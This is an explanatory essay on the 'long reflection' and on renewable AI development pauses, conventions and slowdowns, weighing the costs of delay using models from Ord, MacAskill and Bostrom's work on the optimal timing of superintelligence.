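# Buying time for humanity to reflect before lasting decisions: renewable pauses, conventions and slowdowns

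## Why people want time to reflect before lasting decisions

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is worth aiming for before it acts irreversibly. It would begin once humanity had made the risk of catastrophe very low. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, argued for it in interviews from 2018 onwards and in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). MacAskill's later work ties the idea to AI, because the world might face many irreversible decisions within a few years if machines can do research.

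*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea, and their case starts from past moral errors. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics all his life and still defended slavery, on the grounds that some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as bad, without knowing which ones. If he is right, a society that made its present values permanent would make its mistakes permanent too. Waiting therefore has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The argument also depends on further thinking about ethics making progress, as MacAskill grants. Someone who expects moral philosophers to be having the same arguments in 10,000 years has much less reason to wait.

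### Lock-in

Waiting is useful mainly because some decisions are hard to reverse. People can usually change course later, as when legislatures repeal laws, and even empires that looked permanent have fallen. The exception is lock-in, a state in which some values, rulers or institutions can no longer change, or can change only with enormous difficulty.

A dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and supporters, any of whom may desert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could end that dependence and help a ruler stay in power permanently. An army, police force and civil service made up of AI systems loyal to the ruler would have no reason to switch sides. The ruler could also store and copy those systems unchanged, so their loyalty need not fade over generations. Scriptures and constitutions already help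 religions and states last for centuries in roughly this way, but people still have to interpret them.

The regime could start without the means to rule forever and acquire them over time. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of ten years in office. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. He uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the point at which a group can keep using each period in power to secure a longer one, indefinitely. The regime could still fall. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each successive period, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten. But those ten periods would add up to over 10,000 years, and a regime that got better at entrenching itself would have better odds.

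The other standard example is the division of space. Countries have often used a temporary technological lead to gain lasting territory. Russia's territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes much of the modern Russian state's power to the land it inherited. There is far more to gain in space. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to move its industry off the planet could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. Beyond the solar system, the paper puts the number of reachable galaxies at about ten billion. The minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute.

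The first claim on a star system would be permanent if defenders have the advantage over attackers, which is probably true according to the paper. This is a guess, since nobody has fought an interstellar war or built the weapons for one, so the interstellar case is less certain than the political one. The case for the Solar System doesn't depend on this guess, because a big enough industrial lead could let its owner dominate everyone else either way.

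### Why the decisions might all arrive at once

People worry that an intelligence explosion could force many such decisions in a short time. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast technological progress that begins when AI takes over the work of improving AI. Ordinary politics might be enough if the decisions came up one at a time over several centuries.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its forecast on a comparison of growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI models became roughly ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and the stock of chips for running them grew about 2.5 times. Together, these trends increase the amount of research-relevant work that AI could do about 25-fold a year. This makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of the world's research, but once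 its share rivals the human one, total research effort starts growing at something like the AI rate.

The paper's model of how much this would speed up technology allows for discoveries getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In that model, fitting a century of progress at recent rates into a decade takes about a 600-fold rise in research effort, or roughly a doubling every year. The paper's conservative scenario has effort growing fivefold a year. Research also needs laboratories, factories and drug trials, which extra thinking can't speed up much. The counterargument is that mathematics, computer science and simulation depend on these far less, and that abundant AI labour would design much better experiments. The paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. That conclusion relies on the AI trends continuing for years,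 although the conservative scenario assumes they weaken and doesn't require AI to speed up its own development.

People wouldn't speed up to match faster technological progress. The paper illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. It is as if technology kept its historical pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

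The decisions in that squeezed decade would include who commands automated armies, what rights AI systems have, who may claim resources in space, and perhaps what a world constitution says. Well-behaved superintelligent advisers would help, according to the paper, but people could not leave everything to them. Some decisions would come up before such advisers exist, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them before the intelligence explosion.

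### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reach existential security, then hold the long reflection, and then achieve its potential. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that securing the future is the one task that only people alive now can do, and that later generations can decide what an ideal world looks like.

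An existential risk, in Ord's sense, threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. Existential security is his term for a state in which that risk is low and stays low. The second half of the definition matters more than it might seem, and *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of the book, reproduces Ord's arithmetic for it. Hold the risk at 1% per century and humanity lasts another hundred centuries on average. Cut it by a tenth each century instead, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

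(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

The product stays that high because the risks form a shrinking series that adds up to only 10%, however many centuries follow.

The same sums show that humanity is unlikely to survive a long reflection unless the risk per century is low. Ord told Wiblin that he put the risk over the next century at about one in six. Five centuries at that level would leave humanity a 40% chance of surviving. Ten thousand years at 1% per century gives about 37%. For a million years, a 99% chance of survival would require a risk of about one in a million per century. Ord thinks natural hazards such as asteroids can't add up to much more than one in 10,000 per century. If the true figure were close to that limit, a million-year reflection would need protection from natural hazards as well as from weapons and AI. A longer reflection therefore requires the first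 phase to reduce risk further.

Ord gave the interviewer Andy Fitch some examples of questions people would consider in the second phase, such as how humanity should govern a growing number of planets, and whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or change in different directions over millions of years. He imagines a public conversation that people join if they want to, while everyone else gets on with other projects. Most of life and most kinds of progress would carry on, and he compares the period to the Renaissance. He thinks humanity can act before it finishes the whole inquiry, as long as it has enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims before each bold step that it might be unable to reverse.

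### How long a reflection

The proposed periods of reflection range from centuries to perhaps a million years. Ord guessed in 2020 that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)". Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years. In January 2018, MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and that September he suggested perhaps a million years.

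MacAskill's figures are estimates of how much time would be worth spending if humanity turned out to need it, so a hundredfold jump in eight months is less odd than it would be in a forecast. He gets them by comparing the wait with the future that follows. Humanity or its successors might last for billions of years, so he likens a 10,000-year wait to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. If the future lasts one billion years, 10,000 years is closer to seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years is about a month. Either wait looks like a small loss compared with getting the answer wrong, at least to someone who gives the far future as much weight as he does. People who would miss out on cures and wealth in the meantime may see the delay differently.

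There are only rough guesses about how long humanity would need to reflect. MichaelA suspected that the process should, or at least would, take less than 10,000 years. MacAskill now thinks it could take anywhere from months to thousands of years, depending largely on whether people insist on working through every argument themselves or accept advice from AI systems. Ord told Wiblin that the reflection could be as long as it needs to be.

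### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill has since made the long reflection part of a wider idea. Forethought's *Viatopia*, an essay he published in January 2026, defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is on course for something close to the best possible future, whichever future that turns out to be. *Why viatopia is important* quotes his earlier description of viatopia as a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open and people make major decisions reflectively. The essay uses the wider term because a long, stable period of debate is one way for a society to be on track, but there may be others.

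MacAskill contrasts the idea with two rivals. The first, utopianism, means designing an ideal end state and heading for it. He objects that each generation's confident designs have looked dreadful to later ones, and he sees no reason why a design from the 2020s would do better. The second is to give up on grand designs and fix the most urgent problems one by one, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill has more sympathy for this approach, but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together and their solutions conflict. For example, a society could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Both address real problems, and a rule of fixing problems one by one doesn't determine which should come first.

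MacAskill tries to settle such questions with the idea of viatopia, by asking what puts a society in a good position to choose later. John Rawls listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests equivalents for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions for choosing a direction well, including keeping options open and making the arrangement stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

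Those last two conflict, since a society that protects its openness this firmly has locked something in. Ord ran into the same difficulty and suggested a commitment like a constitution, which people can change only with great effort. MacAskill calls his own list provisional, and for now viatopia is more a way to test plans than a plan itself. In an interview with Wiblin before the essay came out, he admitted that he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

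### The missing way in

The idea of a long reflection describes a state of the world, with very little about how a hurried and divided world would reach it. Lukas Gloor made the related point, in an article that MichaelA excerpts, that a future run by careful, modest people who are willing to change their minds has already avoided most of what could go wrong. Bad futures mostly come from irreversible events that happen before such people are in charge, and a plan for what they should do once in charge doesn't help prevent those events.

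Ord's ordering may not work in practice either. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* reports an objection from Felix Stocker, shared by the economist Robin Hanson, that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space and human enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to consider. MacAskill now regards a deliberative pause lasting centuries as politically impossible.

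Several proposals try to gain time for reflection through smaller steps, and they restrain development in different ways. A pause halts a defined activity, such as training the most capable AI models, for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately limited pace.

- **A renewable pause:** the country that leads in AI stops frontier development for a month, then decides whether it needs longer.
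- **An international convention:** once AI reaches human level and does what its operators intend, the leading country invites every other country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world that follows, which could be a temporary one.
- **A negotiated slowdown:** governments agree to hold AI development to a limited pace for a decade or more.
- **Postponing single decisions:** most development goes ahead, and governments put off only the steps that nobody could later reverse, such as handing out claims to other star systems.

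## What a year of delay costs and what it could gain

All four proposals accept some loss now for a better chance of choosing well later. People who disagree about the proposals often disagree about the size of that loss. A year's delay is a tiny loss to someone who counts everyone who might ever live, but a large one to someone who counts only people alive today, since about 170,000 of them die every day and advanced AI might have saved many of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done both calculations, 23 years apart.

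### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by settling space late, while stars burn energy that a civilisation could have used to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. His higher estimate assumes that people could live as simulated minds on computers around the stars. One star might power 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10^17, so the loss comes to about 10^29 potential lives a second. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^16, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the number being huge.

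Bostrom still concludes that a utilitarian who counts possible future people should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives and a delay would lose only a small fraction of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now might shift the date of settlement by years or decades. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use his phrase for the larger loss, that of never settling space or settling it badly.

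The argument also works for non-utilitarians who care about things such as friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they think that more of these is better and that a good life in a million years counts about as much as one today. It doesn't work for someone who sees no loss in a happy person never being born.

By Bostrom's exchange rate, a delay of 10 million years would reduce the future's value by less than 1%, so each year of delay would reduce it by less than a billionth on average. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts about ten billion reachable galaxies, so this is equivalent to losing fewer than ten galaxies a year.

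### When a delay pays

A delay is worth it if

rise in the probability of a good outcome × value at stake > value lost during the delay

Suppose the probability of a good outcome is 50% without a delay, and each year of waiting loses a billionth of the future's value. A ten-year delay would then lose one part in 100 million of that value, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the probability of a good outcome by more than one in 200 million.

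That leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. The table includes this risk, at an illustrative 1% per century, and its last column shows how high each delay would have to raise the probability of a good outcome.

| Delay | Share of resources lost | Chance of catastrophe while waiting | Probability needed, up from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 1 in 12 billion | 1 in 120,000 | 50.0004% |
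| Ten years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% |
| A thousand years | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10 | 55.3% |

The risk column is about 100,000 times larger than the resources column. So even for someone who cares mostly about the far future, the galaxies lost by waiting hardly matter, and the main drawback is that another disaster might come first. If the risk were as high as Ord's one in six per century, a ten-year delay would need to reach 50.9%. But part of his estimate is risk from AI, which a pause might reduce.

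These thresholds are low, but a delay might not meet them. It could make a good outcome less likely, for instance if careful developers stop and careless ones carry on. Under the rule, waiting would then be a mistake even if it had no other downside. Nobody has measured how much a given pause would change the odds of a good outcome, so the rule mostly shows how small an improvement would justify a delay.

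### What waiting has to teach

A delay can improve the odds through option value. Keeping a choice open is valuable only if people might learn something that changes what they choose.

Suppose governments must choose between two permanent schemes for dividing up space, and they think the first is 60% likely to be better. If they choose it now, they have a 60% chance of being right. If they first held a ten-year debate that would reach the right answer 70% of the time, they should follow its verdict whichever scheme it favored, which would raise their chance of being right to 70%. That gain of ten percentage points is far more than the roughly 0.05 points needed to justify a ten-year delay in the table.

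If the debate reached the right answer only 55% of the time, it would add nothing, because even after a verdict for the second scheme, the first would still be about 55% likely to be better and governments would still pick it. Waiting would also add nothing if the debate were excellent but the governments had already promised the first scheme to their allies.

### The case for haste

Bostrom noted in 2003 that his argument leads to a different conclusion on a person-affecting view. This is a view that counts benefits and harms only to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and under which it is no loss if possible people are never born. If nobody alive would live to see space settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people, a harm he put in the same range as poverty and disease. But a cure for ageing might let some of them live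 long enough to benefit from space settlement. The technology would have to arrive before they died, so speed would matter as well as safety.

Bostrom (2026) models this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them immediately, but without which the disease will eventually kill them. At today's death rate, about 5 million people would die during a one-month delay and about 620 million during a ten-year delay. A delay puts these people at risk, although superintelligence wouldn't save all of them, since it might fail or take time to help.

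His simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a critic that he wasn't calling a 97% risk acceptable, and that the figure only marks where life expectancy stops rising.

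### How long the model says to wait

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe over time. This version has four inputs: the annual death rate before launch (one in 40), the annual death rate after a successful launch (one in 1,400), the initial risk, and how fast research cuts it.

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a much longer life, a combined loss of about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel from the start, so the best delay is only eight months.

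In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch and s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If research cuts the risk by half each year, the threshold is about 3%. It is 19% if research cuts a tenth each year, and 69% if it cuts only a hundredth. Slow safety research therefore leads to launching at terrible odds, because people would die faster than the odds improved. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

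| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Several of these results depend heavily on how people value the future within their own lives. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best policy is to launch immediately. If people discount each later year of life by 3%, the best delay becomes 29 years, because distant centuries of life are then worth much less to them than staying alive today. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best policy is again to launch immediately. Adding a typical degree of risk aversion makes the best delay 4.4 years. The best delay varies much less when waiting reduces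 the risk quickly. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the same three changes only move it between about seven and eleven years.

Bostrom's more elaborate version has two phases. The first lasts until developers have an AI system they could deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. He assumes that safety research speeds up in the second phase, since researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. The risk first falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, then at 5% or 10% for five years, and finally at 2% indefinitely.

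If such a system existed today, with 5% in the third stage, the best pause would be under four months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. These lengths are the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows down, so they reflect his guesses about safety research more than evidence about it. If people could also speed up the first phase, they often should, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, the system is five years away by default and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is to skip straight to having the system, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned.

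He also uses the model to study option value. In this version nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails 80% of its tests. Developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly. In both, developers do around 3% better on average because they wait longer when waiting helps. The gain disappears if a company has decided to launch regardless of the results.

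### Why the two answers are so far apart

The two calculations use different figures for the loss from a year of delay. In the 2026 model, one in 40 of the people alive die during that year. For someone who counts future generations equally, those deaths are still a loss, but a small one compared with everyone who could live later. The main danger of waiting is then that humanity ends before the launch.

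Changing that one assumption produces most of the gap. With the 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, replacing the 2.5% yearly death rate with a 1% chance per century that humanity ends lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 51 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 0.1%. With Ord's figure of one in six per century, the best delay would be about 23 years. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, the gap would be wider, and someone who counts only existing people should launch immediately, while someone who counts future people should wait about 180 years.

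The best delay depends on how long people would live after a successful launch. In the 20% example it is about eight months, and it would fall only to about five months if people lived for a million years. It would rise to about eleven years if AI added only 20 years to the average life. The case for haste therefore depends on AI defeating ageing, or at least improving life a great deal.

Even if we count future people, it can make sense to launch AI before the risk is zero. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. By the same reasoning, selfish actors would accept higher risks. He worried that spreading safety techniques could encourage them to launch, and so might not always reduce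 existential risk.

### Replies about leaving future people out

Bostrom presents the person-affecting view as one consideration among several and doesn't claim it is correct, but many readers objected to basing a whole analysis on it. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that it misses much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he had left out.

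Oliver Habryka objected more harshly, comparing the view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others to avoid it. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. He also pointed out that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste far beyond the lives of today's voters. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on those than on comforts for people alive now. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

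The evidence on Bostrom's side shows that most people care less about future generations than about themselves and their families, but his model goes further and gives people who don't yet exist no weight. One reader reran the simple version for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, and found that every launch moved back by at least four years. In the 20% example, the launch moved from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. By Bostrom's 2003 exchange rate, those 12 or so points would justify more than 120 million years of delay, and here they take about ten. I think this is the most useful reply because it assumes so little altruism.

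The same reader noticed that the model treats a 20% chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of 20% of people. Most people would be horrified by the second, yet it is better for the future because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. That distinction is fair, but the model still has no way to count the lost future.

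Within the person-affecting view, old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving them priority would shorten the best delay. They may disagree if they think the risk is high. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

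Better medicine would bring the two answers closer together. If death rates fell to one in 1,400 before the launch, existing people would lose much less by waiting. For a system available today with a 50% initial risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Bostrom told a commenter that if people were safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly. He does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence.

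## Short pauses that can be renewed

Of the four proposals, the renewable pause requires the least at the start. MacAskill described it in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (Forethought, October 2025) as the good version of lock-in escape velocity, the danger that rulers keep using each period in power to secure a longer one. He thinks people who want time to reflect could extend it in the same way. Bootstrapping here means using a short period of reflection to decide on a longer or deeper one, and repeating the step as long as needed.

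Rulers can extend both how much they control and for how long. A group might first make sure it stays in office, and only later fix particular laws or values. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal norms that gradually lead to many more. Nobody needs a grand plan, so society could pass the point of no return well before anyone has the means to rule forever. MacAskill thinks a group could probably reach that point already, given how soon human-level AI might arrive.

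Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives the American founders as a possible example. They wrote liberal values into the US Constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for about two and a half centuries and become more powerful. If the United States then won the race to superintelligence and AI systems enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the very distant future. They could not bind people that far ahead, but each period of influence made the next one more likely.

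### One month, then another

In MacAskill's example of the good version, the country leading in AI halts frontier development for one month as an intelligence explosion is starting. At the end of the month, the people in charge may reasonably decide that they need longer and extend the pause by another month. By the end of the second month, they might see that a few more months would be valuable and extend it again. The pause could become very long without anyone ever agreeing to a long one.

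One reason to start with a short pause is that a month is politically feasible, while a ban lasting decades isn't. The leading country could plausibly pause alone for a month and still be ahead afterwards, so it wouldn't need a treaty first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) similarly argues that a lead gives a country room to stop and start AI development during the intelligence explosion.

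This reason gets weaker with every renewal. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its rivals carry on at full speed. Six one-month pauses would use up the whole lead. If each pause were twice as long as the last, the first two would use three months, and the third would leave the leader a month behind. To pause for longer than its lead, the leader would need its rivals to stop too, so it would have to spend the early months negotiating. Measuring the lead in months could also be misleading. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that even a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion because progress keeps accelerating. A month's pause would then lose the leader more of its advantage if a rival were close enough to begin its own intelligence explosion in that month.

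MacAskill's other reason is that people would choose the length of the pause when they know more. Someone who commits today to a ten-year pause has to guess how dangerous AI will be, how far ahead the leader will be and what people will still need to work out. Decision-makers at the end of the first month would know much more about these things and would have better AI advisers than anyone has now.

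*Which questions can't we punt?*, a February 2026 essay on AI strategy, supports this approach of deciding late. It argues that waiting will keep producing more and better thinking, even deep into an intelligence explosion, and that people should generally postpone whatever they can. It still recommends a little low-effort analysis of postponed questions, in case postponing them was a mistake.

But most of the improvement in AI advice comes from developing better AI, which a pause stops. After a year's pause, the AI advisers might be only slightly better than at the start, although they would have had a year to work and people would have had a year to read the results. The prospect of better advice is therefore a strong reason to leave the length open until the pause begins, but a weaker reason to renew it. A government that mainly wanted better advisers might do better to let development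 continue for a while and pause later.

### Reflecting more deeply

Bootstrapping can also increase the depth of reflection. MacAskill suggests that if the most important decision-makers reflected just a little, they might realise that they should reflect much more. Once past some minimal threshold, they would want to reflect as much as possible. For example, ministers might meet to divide up the resources of the Solar System, and find within a week that they can't agree on whether AI systems should get a share. They would then need to consider which beings matter morally, and a month would no longer seem long enough for that.

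This could make a pause last, because people who discover how much they have missed are more likely to vote for another month. But thinking about a question for a while can make people more confident in their original answer. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes an extreme version, in which future technology lets people edit their beliefs and preferences. A religious believer might choose to obey a favourite teacher and never to lose the wish to obey, so later reflection would not undo the choice.

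The essay also argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents, whereas a dictator never has to hear the other side. MacAskill's threshold therefore seems easier to reach if some of the people deciding on renewals disagree and can say so. A pause run by one leader and a few loyal advisers could last for years without anyone thinking more deeply.

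### A simple model of renewal

MacAskill gives no probabilities, so it's hard to tell from his example how long such a pause would usually last. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and isn't his. Suppose the first period lasts one month, each renewal happens with probability p, and each period is r times as long as the one before. The expected total length in months is

1 + rp + (rp)² + (rp)³ + … = 1 / (1 − rp), if rp is less than 1

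If rp is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the expected total grows without limit.

If a one-month pause can be renewed a month at a time, with an 80% chance of each renewal, its expected total length is five months. Reaching two years takes 23 renewals in a row, which happens about 0.6% of the time. If each period is instead twice as long as the last, five renewals give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 months, and the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

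| Chance of each renewal | Periods | Expected total | Chance of reaching two years | Chance of reaching ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | equal months | 1.7 months | under 1 in a billion | negligible |
| 40% | doubling | 5 months | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | equal months | 5 months | 0.6% | negligible |
| 80% | doubling | no limit | 41% | 26% |
| 95% | equal months | 20 months | 31% | 0.2% |
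| 95% | doubling | no limit | 81% | 74% |

Longer periods help so much because they leave fewer points at which the pause can end. To have a 50% chance of lasting ten years, a pause renewed every month would need a 99.4% chance of renewal at each vote. If each period were twice as long as the last, it would need only an 89% chance each time. MacAskill's example of one month, then another, then a few months falls somewhere between the two.

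With doubling periods and an 80% chance of renewal, 59% of pauses would be over within 15 months, and the expected total is unlimited only because a few would last for an enormous time. About one in 18 would last more than a thousand years if the chance of renewal stayed at 80% when the next period was centuries long. That is hard to believe, since people would presumably hesitate more before agreeing to another 500 years than to another month.

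If p stays at any fixed value below 1, the pause is certain to end eventually. A pause with a real chance of continuing indefinitely needs p to rise towards 1, and to rise quickly enough. Suppose the chance of ending is 20% at the first vote and halves at each later one. The chance that the pause never ends is then

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65%

Ord reasons the same way about existential security, where the risk has to keep shrinking. But if the chance of renewal goes 4/5, 5/6, 6/7 and so on, it also rises towards 1, and the pause is still certain to end eventually. The chance of surviving n renewal votes is 4/(n + 4), so only one pause in ten gets through 36 of them.

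The chance of renewal could seem to rise even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose half of all possible leaders are impatient and renew 62% of the time, and the other half are patient and renew 98% of the time. An outsider who doesn't know which kind is in charge would give the first renewal an 80% chance. After five renewals, the leader is probably patient, and the chance of a sixth is about 95%. A pause renewed monthly has a 31% chance of reaching two years, compared with 0.6% if every leader renewed 80% of the time. So if people differ a lot in patience, the choice of who makes the decision may matter more than anything that happens during the pause.

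In the model, a pause that ends because people have finished counts the same as one that ends because they have given up. MacAskill wants the process to take only as long as it needs, which might be months. If decision-makers had settled what they needed to after four months, a lapse would be a success, and a high p would just waste time.

### Where the comparison with rulers breaks down

The comparison with a ruler assumes that something raises the chance of renewal. Jacob Watts, replying to Forethought's essay on the EA Forum, doubted that anything equivalent does so for reflection. A ruler wants to stay in power throughout, and power helps him get more of it. During a pause, the motives of the people in charge are changing, so it's less clear why each period should lead to a longer one. Watts guessed that MacAskill was assuming that further deliberation is a good idea and that deliberating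 makes people better able to see this.

I think Watts is right about the difference, and the case for the ruler's motive is strong. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that almost anyone with power has a reason to keep it a little longer, because it helps them protect or promote whatever they value. Democrats and fascists might each fear that the other would take over. The essay gives many examples of leaders and churches that crushed their rivals, from the 13th-century crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* gives no historical example of a short pause for reflection growing into a long one.

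Rulers also gain the means to stay in power. Ten years in office might give them time to build a surveillance system and a loyal police force, which would make it easier to rule for another twenty. By contrast, a country that pauses alone loses part of its lead every month, so each renewal is harder. It could offset this by using the pause to make renewal easier, for example by developing ways to check that rivals have stopped too. If officials only talked about philosophy for a month, they might reflect well but lose too much of their lead to pause for a second month.

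However, leaders may have a fixed motive to delay that doesn't depend on wanting to reflect. *How to Make the Future Better* argues that most decision-makers, including the leaders of both the United States and China, would want to slow down a very rapid intelligence explosion. An economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilising, and people who already hold power would be unlikely to risk losing it. This motive could keep p high from the first month. But leaders who renew a pause to protect their own position have no reason to reflect during it, or to end it once others have finished reflecting, which is one way a pause could become permanent.

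Other motives would push p down. Companies would have expensive computers that they couldn't use for frontier training. By Bostrom's count, about 5 million people would die during each month of delay, and their families might blame the pause. These pressures would probably grow over time, so supporters can't assume that after a pause passes its first vote, the next will be easier to win.

### The slippery slope

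MacAskill hopes that a short pause will become a long one, which is what opponents of a pause would fear. OscarD, another commenter under the essay, liked the idea but expected people who favour faster technology to see a brief, extendable pause as a slippery slope to stopping AI indefinitely. He thought that emphasising extensions might make it harder to build a coalition for even the first month. But he thinks honesty matters, so he didn't conclude that supporters should hide the possibility of extensions.

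Slippery-slope arguments are often weak because nobody explains why the first step would lead to the next, but here the supporters have explained it themselves. An opponent might accept a one-month pause but think that anything over a year would be a disaster. In the model with an 80% chance of renewal, a pause with equal one-month periods has about a 7% chance of lasting more than a year. With doubling periods, the chance is 51%. The opponent could reasonably accept the pause with equal periods and fight the one with doubling periods, though both start with the same month.

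Supporters could offer a maximum length, or require a larger majority for each extension. Either would make the first month easier to get and the later months less likely. A firm maximum of three months would remove most of the opponents' worry, but also most of what MacAskill wants from bootstrapping. The two sides might still agree to a one-month pause with a vote at the end if supporters expect the month of reflection to persuade people to continue and opponents expect a month without a disaster to persuade them to stop.

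### Gradual lock-in through temporary rules

MacAskill applies the same method to constitutions. Delegates to an international convention could write a temporary constitution that lasts a year, then renegotiate it, and repeat this until they are ready for a permanent one. Watts objected that this might describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month, then a year, then longer. An outside observer might be unable to tell whether ever longer interim constitutions meant that people were thinking more carefully or just getting stuck.

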